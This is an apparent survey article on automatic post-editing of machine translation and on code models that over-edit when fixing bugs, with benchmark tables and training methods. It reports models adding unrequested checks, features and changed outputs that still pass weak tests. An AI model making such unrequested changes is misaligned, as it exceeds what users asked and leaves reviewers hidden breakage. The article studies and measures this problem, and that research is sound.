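WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, began running competitions in automatic post-editing in 2015. Bhattacharyya, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the WMT 2023 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing*, describe a round in which no official entry beat the baseline of leaving every translation unchanged. The teams had 18,000 corrected translations from English into Marathi to train on, and 1,000 new ones to edit. The baseline had a translation edit rate (TER, where lower is better) of 26.6, and only an entry submitted two months late did better.

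| Run | Sentences changed | Improved | Made worse | TER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late entry, with a gate | 244 | 110 | 102 | 25.74 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26.60 |
| Best official run | 374 | 153 | 165 | 27.73 |
| GPT-3.5, asked for edits | 931 | 187 | 709 | 54.59 |
| GPT-3.5, asked for edits and reasons | 989 | 193 | 777 | 58.55 |

The numbers of improved and worsened sentences don't add up to the number changed because some changes left a sentence's TER the same. With the simpler prompt, GPT-3.5 improved 34 more sentences than the best official run but worsened 544 more.

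Of the late entry's changes that affected the score, 52% were improvements, compared with 48% for the best official run. The break-even point should be near 50%, because making a correct word wrong raises TER as much as fixing a wrong word lowers it, and TER doesn't include the time a reader spends on review. If an unnecessary edit did four times as much harm as a needed one did good, as in the example with a threshold of 0.8, even the late entry would have been worse than leaving the translations unchanged.

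Bhattacharyya and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the test set. About 45% of its translations were perfect or nearly so, with a TER below 5, and an editing system could do little except make them worse. About another 20% were so bad that they needed a new translation. The first group is another example of the base-rate effect, which also appears across the years. In the rounds from 2015 to 2022, the correlation between the do-nothing TER and the best system's improvement on it was above 0.83. In 2020, English–Chinese translations started at a TER of 59.49, and the best system lowered it by 12.13 points. In 2019, English–Russian translations started at 16.16, and the best system raised the TER by 0.43.

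Four professional translators also rated the Marathi output from 0 to 100. The untouched translations averaged 65.9, the best official run 66.6 and the human corrections 83.8, so there was much room for improvement. The GPT-3.5 run with reasons rewrote 99% of the sentences and averaged 64.8, only about a point below the untouched text, although its TER was more than twice as high. Many of the changes that raised its TER were probably acceptable rewordings, but the rewriting did not improve the translations on average.

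### Preferential changes

Like the scores for grammar correction, TER uses one person's version as the right answer, and that person may have changed more than was necessary. Under professional guidelines, post-editors should avoid preferential changes, which replace acceptable wording with wording the editor likes better, but it isn't always clear which changes are preferential.

van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter edits*, give an example from a Dutch translation of "How to find out if you're flying on a Boeing?" The machine had used "ontdekken" (discover), and an automatic editor suggested "erachter komen" (find out). The suggestion is more idiomatic, but a Dutch reader would understand either. A human translation of the sentence happens to use "erachter" too, so a comparison with it would favor the swap. If the human had chosen "ontdekken", the same swap would count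 as an error.

The researchers also compared the passages that individual translators had changed with the passages that two translators had both changed. The average agreement was 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect match. Translators working on the same text left alone much of what their colleagues changed. An editor that leaves good wording alone can therefore lose points because one person preferred something else, and a do-nothing TER of 26.6 doesn't mean that a quarter of the words are wrong.

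### Quality estimation as a gate

Quality estimation predicts how good a translation is without comparing it to a human translation. COMETKiwi, a widely used model, was trained on human ratings of earlier translations. It takes the source text and the translation and returns a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means perfect. Other estimators label each word as OK or BAD, or mark passages as minor or major errors.

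A gate can use these estimates to choose between the original and the edited sentence, to protect words that already look right, or to decide which sentences to edit. *Can QE-informed (Re)Translation lead to Error Correction?* (Padmanabhan, 2025) traces all three uses to work from 2018.

#### Choosing between two versions

The late entry of 2023 let an estimator choose between the original and the edited sentence. Its developers, from Huawei and Xiamen University, used the method again at WMT 2024 for translations from English into Hindi and Tamil. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *HW-TSC's Participation in the WMT 2024 QEAPE Task*, describe the rule, which is to score both versions with COMETKiwi and keep the higher one. On the development data, it helped in one language and hurt in the other:

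| TER | Hindi | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 58.44 | 29.63 |
| Editor without the gate | 37.16 | 45.31 |
| Editor with the gate | 43.77 | 27.66 |

The Tamil editor made the translations far worse, but adding the gate turned this loss into a gain of two points. The Hindi translations were poor to begin with, and the editor had already removed more than a third of the errors. Here the gate rejected too many edits, restoring originals that the editor had improved. Yu and colleagues suspect that the estimates were not accurate enough for Hindi.

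The rule also ignores how often the editor is right in each language. A developer could require the edited sentence to score clearly higher than the original in Tamil but accept a slightly lower score in Hindi, and use sentences with known corrections to set both margins. But a margin set on one subject might not suit another. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) warns that the relationship between estimated and actual quality may vary by domain, though its samples were too small to test this.

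#### Protecting words that look right

Deoghare, Kanojia and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Giving the Old a Fresh Spin*, limit what the editor can change while it writes its output. An editor normally writes one word (or part of a word) at a time and keeps several of the most probable partial sentences, a method called beam search. Here, an estimator first labels every word of the translation, and neighbouring words labelled OK form protected phrases. The program tracks which protected phrases each partial sentence contains, and the finished sentence must include all of them. The editor can still write new words around them.

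| TER | German | Hindi | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 19.06 | 47.43 | 22.93 |
| Editor with beam search | 18.91 | 21.48 | 19.39 |
| Editor with protected phrases | 18.26 | 19.62 | 17.95 |
| Editor with protected phrases and perfect labels | 17.74 | 19.43 | 17.31 |
| Editor with top-k sampling, no labels | 18.43 | 19.46 | 18.18 |

Preventing the editor from changing text labelled OK lowered translation edit rate (TER) by 0.65, 1.86 and 1.44 points. This protection mattered most for German, where the translations were already good. The ordinary editor beat the unedited German translations by only 0.15 points, and protection increased the margin to 0.80. With protection, fewer outputs were worse than the original translation. The main risk is that a wrong OK label forces the editor to keep an error.

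The last row of the table weakens the case for protection. Top-k sampling picks each word at random from the most probable candidates and uses no quality estimates. It came within about 0.2 points of protection for German and Marathi and did slightly better for Hindi, although the researchers had picked the best k for each language. Much of the gain may therefore come from moving away from beam search rather than from knowing which words were right.

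#### Editing only the weak sentences

*Automatic Post-Editing for Machine Translation* (2019) tested running an automatic editor only on sentences that a quality estimator rated as poor. The resulting translations were slightly worse than when the editor ran on every sentence. Even when the true quality of each sentence was known, selecting sentences this way gave worse results than the best editors achieved without it. Quality labels on individual words did help.

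The editors in these tests had comfortably beaten the do-nothing baseline, so skipping a sentence often meant missing a correction. This kind of trigger also applies to whole sentences, so it can skip a mostly good sentence that has one word in need of fixing. Triggers should be more useful with today's better translations, because more of the sentences they skip need no edits.

### One segment through a gate

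WMT (2025) published a sample segment for its error-correction task. The English sentence is "Come on, Tenuk, you've shapeshifted into a Thraki before!" and the Icelandic translation, which scored 41 out of 100, is "Vertu nú Tenuk, þú hefur breytt um lögun í Thraki áður!" A major-error marker covers roughly the opening words "Vertu nú Tenuk", literally a command to be Tenuk. A minor-error marker covers roughly "breytt um lögun í Thraki" (changed shape into a Thraki).

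Padmanabhan entered a system in the task that combined a trigger with protected words. It replaces marked passages with blanks according to these rules:

- At a score of 0.90 or above, it blanks nothing.
- Between 0.50 and 0.90, it blanks the major errors, or the minor ones if there are no major ones.
- At 0.50 or below, it blanks every marked passage.

The Icelandic segment scores 0.41, so the system blanks both passages. Only "þú hefur" (you have) and "áður" (before) remain, and a language model fills in the rest using the English sentence as a guide. At a score of 0.70, the system would have blanked only the opening words, and at 0.93 it would have left the sentence unchanged.

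A gate like Yu and colleagues' could then check the result. If an estimator scores the original at 0.41 and the new version at 0.55, the gate keeps the new version. If the new version scores 0.38, the gate restores the original.

Padmanabhan's system had no such final check, and on average it made translations worse. In one Japanese story, the model left the English word "heartbreak" between underscores in the middle of a sentence, which a comparison with the original might have caught.

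### The 2025 task and its winner

The 2025 task covered translations from English into six languages. The organisers asked for better translations "with as few changes as possible" and supplied quality scores and error markers to help. They measured improvement with COMET, a learned quality score related to COMETKiwi. The main measure, ΔCOMET, is the score of the corrected translation minus that of the original, so doing nothing scores exactly zero. A second measure relates the improvement to the amount of editing:

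gain-to-edit ratio = quality improvement / TER between the original and corrected translations

Suppose one editor raises COMET by 0.02 with 40 edits per 100 words, and another raises it by 0.01 with five. Dividing gain by edit rate gives 0.0005 and 0.002, so the second editor gains four times as much per edit. The ratio is less useful when editors lower the score, because it favors the one who makes more edits. A loss of 0.01 gives −0.001 with 10 edits per 100 words but −0.00025 with 40. The ratio is undefined for the do-nothing baseline, which has no gain and no edits.

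The organisers ranked entries by ΔCOMET, and Padmanabhan's main entry won with little editing. Up to six language models, depending on the language, translated each English segment from scratch without seeing the existing translation. COMETKiwi then scored the new versions and the existing translation, and the system returned whichever scored highest. Its ΔCOMET was 0.0201, compared with −0.0108 for the blank-filling system. The existing translation scored highest for 2,829 of about 6,000 segments, so the system left almost half of them unchanged.

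The winning system did not keep its changes few, as requested. Its reported ratios imply between 23 and 29 edits per 100 words for Czech, Icelandic, Russian and Ukrainian. It also chose translations using a score closely related to the one used to evaluate it, and Padmanabhan had no human ratings. Padmanabhan calls the approach impractical because it needs too much computing.

People might not have noticed the improvement either. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) calculated how far apart two translation systems' scores must be for an 80% chance that human raters would also find a significant difference. The gap is 0.017 for a version of COMET that uses a human reference and 0.048 for COMETKiwi, which doesn't. The winner's gain is just above the lower figure and well below the higher one.

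Lavie and colleagues conclude that minimal editing is difficult even with information about translation quality. Poor error markers are one likely reason. In a companion task on locating errors, the best system had an average character-level F1 of 13.5% against one human's markings, compared with 47.5% for a second human. More than 70% of what the best system marked was text the first human had left unmarked, so an editor that relies on such markers will often rewrite good wording.

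### The 2026 round

WMT (2026) dropped error correction from its evaluation tasks and added error-free segment detection, in which systems only decide whether a translation can go out without further human work. WMT defines a segment as error-free if human raters scored it at least 85 out of 100 and marked no errors. The organisers warn that this cut-off depends on how the raters used the scale and may not suit scores from other sources.

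The main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing. One baseline labels every segment as faulty, which is equivalent to sending everything for editing, and it scores 0. A system that scores well could filter segments before they reach any editor.

### Highlights and suggestions for professional translators

The systems so far change the text themselves. Van Tellingen and colleagues tested whether similar technology helps when a person makes the final decision. Eight professional translators corrected eight English–Dutch machine translations of about 200 words each, half of them news and half biomedical. Each translator did two texts in each of four conditions:

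- no help
- highlights from a quality estimator
- highlights on the words that an automatic editor would change
- the same highlights with the editor's suggested wording

Neither speed nor final quality differed significantly between the conditions. The study had only eight translators, who varied a great deal, so it could have missed a modest effect. Six of the eight believed that the suggestions had made them faster. Three said that the highlights had slowed them down, mainly because they had to deal with incorrect ones. This fits the earlier point that a flag alone may take more effort to handle than a finished edit.

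The highlights did help with serious errors, such as a missing negation. The researchers had planted two in each text, and translators fixed 20 of 32 without help, 29 of 32 with either kind of highlight and 27 of 32 with suggestions. But the automatic tools had missed five or six of the 16 planted errors, and the researchers marked those by hand. If translators had caught unmarked errors as often as they did without help, the estimator's own highlights would have raised the share fixed from 62.5% to about 82%, rather than to the 91% seen in the experiment. The share could be even lower if people read unmarked text less carefully.

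Translators accepted 49% of the suggestions on average, with individual rates from 27% to 77%. Some of the rejected suggestions were matters of preference, not errors. But if the system had applied every suggestion automatically, about half would have been changes that a professional chose not to make. At that precision, the system should suggest changes and let the translator decide.

### Editing a draft or translating afresh

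In *AI Post-Editing in Production*, Nunziatini and Speroni (2026) studied automatic editing on a much larger scale. They work for Welocalize, a translation company, and were evaluating its product. A language model revises an existing translation using the source, style rules and similar sentences that people have already reviewed. The study covered five kinds of business text and translation from English into ten languages.

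The researchers compared five systems. Two used a language model to edit existing translations. One of these edited Google Translate's output, and the other edited the company's usual mixture of machine translations and stored human translations. The third system used the same model, with the same rules and examples, to translate directly from the source. The other two were Google Translate and DeepL without editing.

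Automatic measures covered 71,262 segments. The edit distance to the human version, on a scale where lower is better, was 0.12 for edited Google output, 0.11 for the edited mixture, 0.20 for direct translation and 0.21 for untouched Google output. Sixty professional translators then judged a sample of 6,618 segments without knowing which system had produced which version:

| System | Ranked first | Share of all errors | Share of major and critical errors |
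|---|---|---|---|
| Edited Google output | 57% | 15.8% | 13.7% |
| Edited company mixture | 47% | 19.1% | 21.7% |
| Untouched Google output | 44% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Direct translation by the language model | 41% | 21.1% | 19.7% |
| Untouched DeepL output | 38% | 23.6% | 25.0% |

Editing Google's output removed about a fifth of its errors and a third of its serious ones. The comparison with Google isn't quite fair, because Google Translate had no access to the client's rules or examples. The comparison with direct translation is fairer, because both systems had the same model and materials, and the existing draft accounted for the difference in results. At WMT 2025, by contrast, fresh translation beat editing, but the editor there was a small model filling in blanks, and an estimator chose among the fresh translations.

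The company's usual setup never edits a sentence that exactly matches a stored translation approved by people. Such matches made up 36% of the segments. It does edit partial matches, which come from similar but not identical sentences. These were 19% of the segments but accounted for 33% of the severe errors. Nunziatini and Speroni suggest filtering out partial matches or giving them a special prompt. The study shows a net benefit, but it doesn't report how often the editor spoiled a correct sentence, so it's unclear how much overcorrection remains.

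### When the editor is stronger than the translator

The same study suggests that an editor needn't be the better translator. On its own, the language model ranked slightly below Google Translate, yet it improved Google's output. *LangMark* (2025), a collection of 206,983 corrected translations from Welocalize and Duke University, provides evidence that a more capable model can also be a worse editor. The original translations came from a system tuned to one company's marketing texts, so leaving them unchanged was an unusually strong baseline. *LangMark* tested eight language models as editors, with 20 similar human-approved translations in each prompt.

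GPT-4o beat the baseline in six of seven languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat it in none, and in every language they scored below their smaller counterparts, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more of the sentences that needed work but also changed more that didn't, while GPT-4o was more selective. As with TER, some of the apparent damage may be acceptable rewording.

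Still, every model made fewer edits than the human linguists, so a model can change too many good sentences and also miss many needed corrections. The models would have to choose better where to edit, because editing less overall would not fix the missed corrections.

These models date from 2024, and their prompt only mentioned that a translation might need no changes. In grammar correction, newer models made far fewer unnecessary edits when the prompt asked for minimal ones. The same may be true in translation, but a developer should first check that the edited translations are better than the unedited ones in the language and subject concerned.

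## Fixing a one-line bug: how much code models rewrite

In the study by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 fixed a one-line bug in a short Python function by adding 60 lines. The bug was an off-by-one error, meaning that a boundary was wrong by one position. The new lines validated the input, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. GPT-5.4's version passed the function's five tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and check the results, but a one-line fix also passed all five, so the tests required none of the extra code.

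The researchers then gave the same function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models whose five repairs all passed, each model's median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60. Newer models did not always make smaller changes than their predecessors.

### Functions with planted faults

Zhu and colleagues took 400 working functions from BigCodeBench, a public collection of Python tasks with solutions and tests. They planted one or two faults in each, for example by changing "<" to "<=", shifting a list index by one or replacing "max" with "min". They kept a faulty function only if it failed its tests. Half of the minimal repairs change a single token, and none changes more than two lines. The functions average about 10 lines, and the longest has 34.

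A small example shows how a few extra checks add to the excess edit distance. Suppose this function should count the values above a limit:

```python
def count_over(values, limit):
    count = 0
    for v in values:
        if v >= limit:
            count += 1
    return count
```

The fault is ">=", which also counts values equal to the limit. The body of the function has 18 tokens and the minimal repair replaces one, so its distance is 1/18, or 0.056. A model might return this instead:

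```python
def count_over(values, limit):
    if not values:
        return 0
    count = 0
    for v in values:
        if v is not None and v > limit:
            count += 1
    return count
```

This version replaces one token and inserts 11, and its body has 29 tokens. The distance is 12/29, or 0.414, and the excess is 0.414 − 0.056 = 0.358.

The first added check is redundant, because the original function already returns 0 for an empty list. The second makes the function silently skip missing values, which used to stop the program with an error.

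The researchers also measured how much each fix added to the code's cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow. The score goes up with each branch, loop or combined condition, and goes up more when these are nested. In the example, the new "if" and the "and" add one point each, so the added complexity is 2, compared with 0 for the minimal repair.

Both measures cover only repairs that passed the tests. Otherwise a model could get a good score by returning the faulty code unchanged.

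### One line in the prompt

The study tested 50 model settings, including some models both with and without reasoning. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 (2026). Each setting received two versions of the request. The plain one ended "Fix and complete my function", and the other added a preservation instruction, "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The table shows some of the results with reasoning on.

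| Model | Passed, plain prompt | Excess distance, plain prompt | Passed, with instruction | Excess distance, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 0.060 | 92.0% | 0.033 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.075 | 93.0% | 0.059 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.097 | 87.8% | 0.048 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.145 | 87.7% | 0.077 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.265 | 77.0% | 0.218 |
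| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 83.3% | 0.159 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.395 | 81.0% | 0.226 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.438 | 78.5% | 0.228 |
| Average of all 50 settings | 81.5% | 0.195 | 83.7% | 0.131 |

The models that rewrote the most did not repair more functions. GPT-5 had the largest excess distance in the study and one of the lowest pass rates, while the two Claude Opus models made the smallest edits and had the highest pass rates.

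The preservation instruction reduced excess distance in all 50 settings, by a third on average. It also reduced added complexity by 26.6% and raised the pass rate by 2.3 points. The pass rate rose in 40 of the 50 settings, probably because models that rewrite less working code break less of it. DeepSeek R1 was an exception, with its pass rate falling from 82.0% to 78.2%. In grammar correction, by contrast, similar instructions made models miss some errors they would otherwise have fixed.

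The instruction helped most with the models that over-edited most, but differences between models remained. GPT-5.5 with the instruction still had about twice the excess distance of Claude Opus 4.7 without it.

The exact wording also matters. Zhu and colleagues tried several versions on Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model:

| Instruction | Passed | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 0.123 |
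| Keep as much of the original as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Find the bug first, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

The three-line limit gave the smallest edits, but no repair in the benchmark needs more than two lines. On ordinary bugs, a fixed limit could prevent a necessary repair. Asking for the smallest possible patch reduced edit size nearly as much without that risk.

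Prompting worked less well in another study. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked models to make requested changes to functions written in Rust by five models. They told Olmo3 7B, a small open model, to change only what was required and to leave names, control flow and error handling alone. This made its edits slightly smaller than an ordinary prompt did on code from three of the five models, and larger on code from the other two. The result may not apply to stronger models, because Olmo3 7B was weak at the task. With the ordinary prompt, it passed all the tests on between 12% and 24% of the functions, depending on which model had written them. Zhong and colleagues turned to training instead.

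The researchers also found that four open models usually made smaller edits to their own functions than to functions written by other models. This was true in 14 of 16 comparisons, but only seven of the differences were statistically significant, and Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't show the pattern. The researchers suspected that models rewrite unfamiliar code in their own style. If so, models may also rewrite code by people whose style differs from theirs, but the study didn't test this.

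### Reasoning, size and the kind of fault

More reasoning does not reliably make edits smaller. With the plain prompt, it slightly reduced excess distance for most models that Zhu and colleagues compared, but slightly increased it for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's excess distance stayed almost unchanged, but its edits added more complexity to the code. With the preservation instruction, reasoning made edits smaller for Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but larger for DeepSeek V3.2.

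In the Qwen2.5-Coder series, a set of older open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models generally repaired more functions but did not always make smaller edits. Excess distance rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

The amount of rewriting also depended on the type of fault. Faults in list slices, which select part of a list, led to the most rewriting, with an excess distance of 0.353. Yet models repaired 87.4% of them, the highest pass rate among the fault types that triggered the most rewriting, so models were not rewriting only the functions they found hard to fix. Wrong list indexes came next, at 0.244. Reversed conditions led models to add the most complexity. Zhu and colleagues think ambiguity causes the rewriting, because a wrong index can look like a sign that the function lacks a safety check, and the model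 then adds several. Only 3 of the 568 faults planted in the main set were slice faults, so their excess distance is less certain than that of the other types.

### What the unneeded changes were

To find out what models add, the researchers collected 10,000 repairs from five leading models, using extra variants of the 400 tasks. Of these, 8,195 passed the tests. About a third of the passing repairs changed no more code than the minimal fix, and half had an excess distance of 0.1 or less. Only 530, or 6.5%, had an excess of at least 0.5, and GPT-5.5 produced 213 of those.

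GPT-5.5 also labelled the 530 large rewrites, without seeing which model had written them. A rewrite could have more than one label.

| Type of change | Share of large rewrites | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extra checks and fallbacks | 64.2% | GPT-5.5 added handling for strings, lists and infinite numbers when one condition was wrong |
| Solving the task again in a different way | 63.2% | DeepSeek V3.2 replaced a simple count of fruit with new dictionaries and loops |
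| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% | GPT-5.5 wrote measurements as one list instead of one record per line |
| New features | 23.6% | DeepSeek V3.2 added an extra curve, a legend and a grid to a chart |
| Backup data or resources | 3.2% | GPT-5.5 added a built-in word list in case the normal one was missing |

Changed outputs are the most worrying category. A program that reads the measurements line by line would stop working after GPT-5.5's repair, even though the function passed its own tests. This category's share is also the least certain, because when five models labeled a sample of repairs, their labels agreed least on it.

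A large edit can be reasonable, because a bug may have several good fixes. One annotator checked 100 passing repairs with a high excess distance and judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes and four were unclear. Excluding the unclear cases, 82.3% were over-edited. With one annotator and 96 cases, the plausible range is about 74% to 89%. Excess distance is therefore a good warning sign, but a reviewer who rejected every large repair would also reject some reasonable ones.

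Three programmers also compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models had written them. Where a majority had a preference, it judged the repair with the smaller excess distance easier to review in 94.8% of cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. The majority favored the repair with less added complexity only about 70% of the time. The programmers were acquaintances of the researchers, but they did not see the scores.

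### Precision and recall for code

Edit distance measures how much a model changed, but not how many of its changes were needed. The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) assesses this using versions of precision and recall. Its developers had language models insert bugs into working programs. The main set has 5,751 programs, each with up to four single-line bugs placed at least three lines apart.

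Recall is the share of planted bugs that the model fixed. To check each bug separately, the developers combine the model's fix for that bug with the known fixes for all the others, and run the tests.

Precision is the share of edited lines that helped to fix a bug. Requiring the exact minimal repair would be too strict, so the developers allow a tolerance of two extra lines per bug:

credited lines for a fixed bug = the smaller of (lines the fix needs) and (lines in the minimal repair + 2)

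precision = total credited lines / total edited lines

Suppose a program has two single-line bugs and a model fixes both but edits 10 lines. One fix needs one line, and the other needs three because the model chose a longer solution that also works. Up to three lines count for each fix, so precision is 4/10, and recall is 1 because both bugs are fixed. Without this allowance for longer fixes, precision would be 2/10. If the second fix had needed six lines, only three of them would have counted.

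The table shows results for models from 2025 on the main set and for newer models on a second set of 484 programs. The second set includes files from real software projects, its bugs can cover several lines, and its tolerance is only one line. All models had instructions to make minimal edits.

| Model | Bugs | Precision | Recall | Programs passing all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Single-line | 71.8% | 81.4% | 75.7% |
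| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Single-line | 71.4% | 83.5% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | Single-line | 45.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | Single-line | 39.7% | 71.7% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Multi-line | 77.8% | 83.4% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Multi-line | 77.8% | 85.6% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Multi-line | 60.9% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | Multi-line | 37.1% | 59.1% | 68.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex score almost equally on tests. But on average, about 28% of the lines Claude edited were not counted as part of the fix, compared with about 60% for GPT-5.1-Codex. A developer reviewing GPT-5.1-Codex's repairs would have to read many more unnecessary changes.

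GPT-5.5 was far more precise than GPT-5.1-Codex on the same multi-line bugs, so OpenAI's models have improved. GPT-5.5 was still less precise than the Claude and Gemini models from the same period, which is consistent with its large excess distance in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

The scores for single-line bugs somewhat understate the models' performance because the developers removed 1,838 programs that at least seven of nine models had repaired perfectly. With those programs included, precision was 78.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex. Recall can also be too low when a model rewrites so much that its fix no longer lines up with the planted bug, which is how GPT-5.1-Codex could pass the tests more often than its recall would suggest.

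The instruction to make minimal edits had a large effect here too. When the developers removed it, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points and GPT-5.1-Codex's fell below 20%. Someone who asks a model to fix a bug without requesting minimal edits may therefore get much less precise edits than the table shows.

### Why feedback from tests did not help

Coding agents can run the tests, read the error messages and try again when a repair fails. The benchmark's developers tested two versions of this process on 500 programs. In the first, a model saw its failed attempts and could revise its repair up to three times. In the second, it had up to three attempts and also received the tests and error messages.

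Both versions raised recall and the share of programs that passed, but precision mostly stayed the same or fell. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the most precise agent, at only about 50%. The developers observed that models often responded to a failed test with another broad rewrite.

One would expect this from such a loop. A failed test prompts the model to change more code, but once every test passes, the loop stops, and nothing prompts the model to remove changes it didn't need.

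Tests may also miss damage to code that the user didn't ask the model to change. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026), in *Edit, But Verify*, examined the tests in EDIT-Bench, a collection of code edits requested by real developers. For 39 of the 91 problems they could run, the tests ran less than three quarters of the edited lines. They judged that 59% of these test suites would not detect extra changes outside the requested area. In one problem, a user wanted to add dropout layers, which randomly switch off parts of a neural network during training. The tests only count those layers, so a model could add them correctly, resize other parts of the network without being asked, and still pass.

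### Is extra validation good engineering?

A programmer might defend some of GPT-5.4's 60 lines as defensive programming, which means checking inputs and handling unexpected values, and can prevent crashes. *AppForge* (2025), which tested models on building Android apps from scratch, presents GPT-5's extra checks for missing values as a strength. Zhu and colleagues' tests can't show whether such checks are useful, because a check for an input that the tests never use counts as unnecessary even if that input occurs later.

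Unlike a new app, an existing function may be part of a program that already checks the input elsewhere, or that relies on the function to fail when the input is wrong. In the counting example, skipping missing values would hide a problem in the data and might make the count too low. A model given only the function can't determine which behaviour the rest of the program needs.

A model's check may also enforce the wrong rule. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) describes a program in which a video post can contain either an embed code or a video file, but not both. The developers' check rejected a file whenever an embed code had been set, even an empty one. A check written by Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B accepted the file if the code was empty. The test that came with the task used a non-empty code, so it could not distinguish between the two rules. The model had been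 asked for this check. A reviewer is even less likely to have a test or description to compare with a check that nobody requested.

The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* examined a sample of repairs that passed the tests and fixed every planted bug, but changed more than necessary. Two thirds changed other code that was already correct, 9.8% added redundant checks, and only 1.9% fixed a real bug that the original programmers had missed. It also examined failed repairs that contained some correct edits. In 39.2% of these, the model had fixed all the planted bugs but broken something else. This supports the view that rewriting working code is risky. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) similarly found that most unneeded code edits in patches to whole repositories changed how the program behaved.

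An agent can program defensively without adding checks everywhere. A prompt in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) tells agents to prepare for unusual inputs, but to fix the reported fault first. It tells them to put checks where data enters the program, avoid duplicate checks, and confirm that valid inputs still work, since a check that rejects valid input "is a new bug". An agent's other precautions can also be redundant. In one task from *ParanoiaEval* (2026), the complete repair is a one-line change, one new test and a run of one test file. Running every test in the project, or adding a validation script, would only repeat checks that the project already runs automatically.

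Extra validation can be good engineering, but it is a separate change from the bug fix. If a check is missing, a model can fix the bug with a minimal edit and mention the missing check in its reply. The developer can then decide whether the program needs it. If it doesn't, ignoring a sentence takes much less effort than reviewing 60 lines of code.

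## Training code models to change less

Developers often train code models with reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, a program scores each one, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For code repair, the score (or reward) is usually 1 if the repair passes its tests and 0 if it fails. A one-line fix and a complete rewrite therefore get the same reward if both pass.

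### What a reward for passing tests teaches

In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how this reward affects the size of repairs. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to repair programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The table shows how often the model's repairs passed, and how often they passed while changing no more lines than the reference repair. The last row is for their own reward, which penalises large edits.

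| Reward in training | Verilog: passed | Verilog: passed with a minimal repair | Python: passed | Python: passed with a minimal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 57.4% | 36.7% | 86.3% | 60.7% |
| Passing tests only | 68.4% | 8.5% | 89.8% | 47.4% |
| Passing tests, with an edit penalty | 68.7% | 68.1% | 91.2% | 81.6% |

Before training, about 64% of the working Verilog repairs were minimal. After training on tests alone, only about 12% were.

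One of the Python tasks was to round a number to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15 and −14.5 becomes −15. The faulty function rounded halves the wrong way, and swapping two function calls would have fixed it. The model trained on tests alone rewrote the whole function. Its version turned −14.5 into −14 and no longer handled empty input. The model trained with the edit penalty changed only the two faulty lines.

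Newer models show a weaker version of the effect. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained three 2026 Qwen models with passing tests as the only reward. All three repaired more programs, but with lower precision. For the largest, a 27-billion-parameter model, precision fell from 49.8% to 43.2%. But the two smaller models changed slightly fewer lines than before, so this reward does not always make repairs longer. The models also over-edited before this training, so the reward can't be the only cause.

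Zhan and colleagues also found that, among a model's attempts at the same task, the correlation between making small edits and passing tests was only 0.13 or 0.14. Training a model to pass more tests therefore only weakly rewards it for editing less.

*An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) gives a reward of zero to any repair that breaks a test the original program passed. This discourages damage that the tests can detect, but it doesn't penalize an unnecessary rewrite that breaks no test.

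### PRepair's edit penalty

Ke and colleagues' method, PRepair, first has the model create its own training material. The model inserts subtle bugs into each correct program, producing 32 versions. The researchers keep the four that differ most from one another and discard any that still pass the tests. This produced 10,242 faulty programs in Python and 11,200 in Verilog.

The model then makes a group of attempts to repair each faulty program. The edit cost D of an attempt is the number of lines changed divided by the number of lines in the faulty program. For each attempt that passes the tests, the penalty P depends on how its edit cost compares with those of the other passing attempts:

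z = (D − mean D) / standard deviation of D

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The reward R is then:

- R = 0 if the attempt fails
- R = 1 if it passes but the share of passing attempts in the group is below α
- R = 1 − βP if it passes and that share is at least α

The condition on α is meant to keep training from favoring small edits before the model can fix the bug. The best setting tested was α = 0.8 and β = 0.05.

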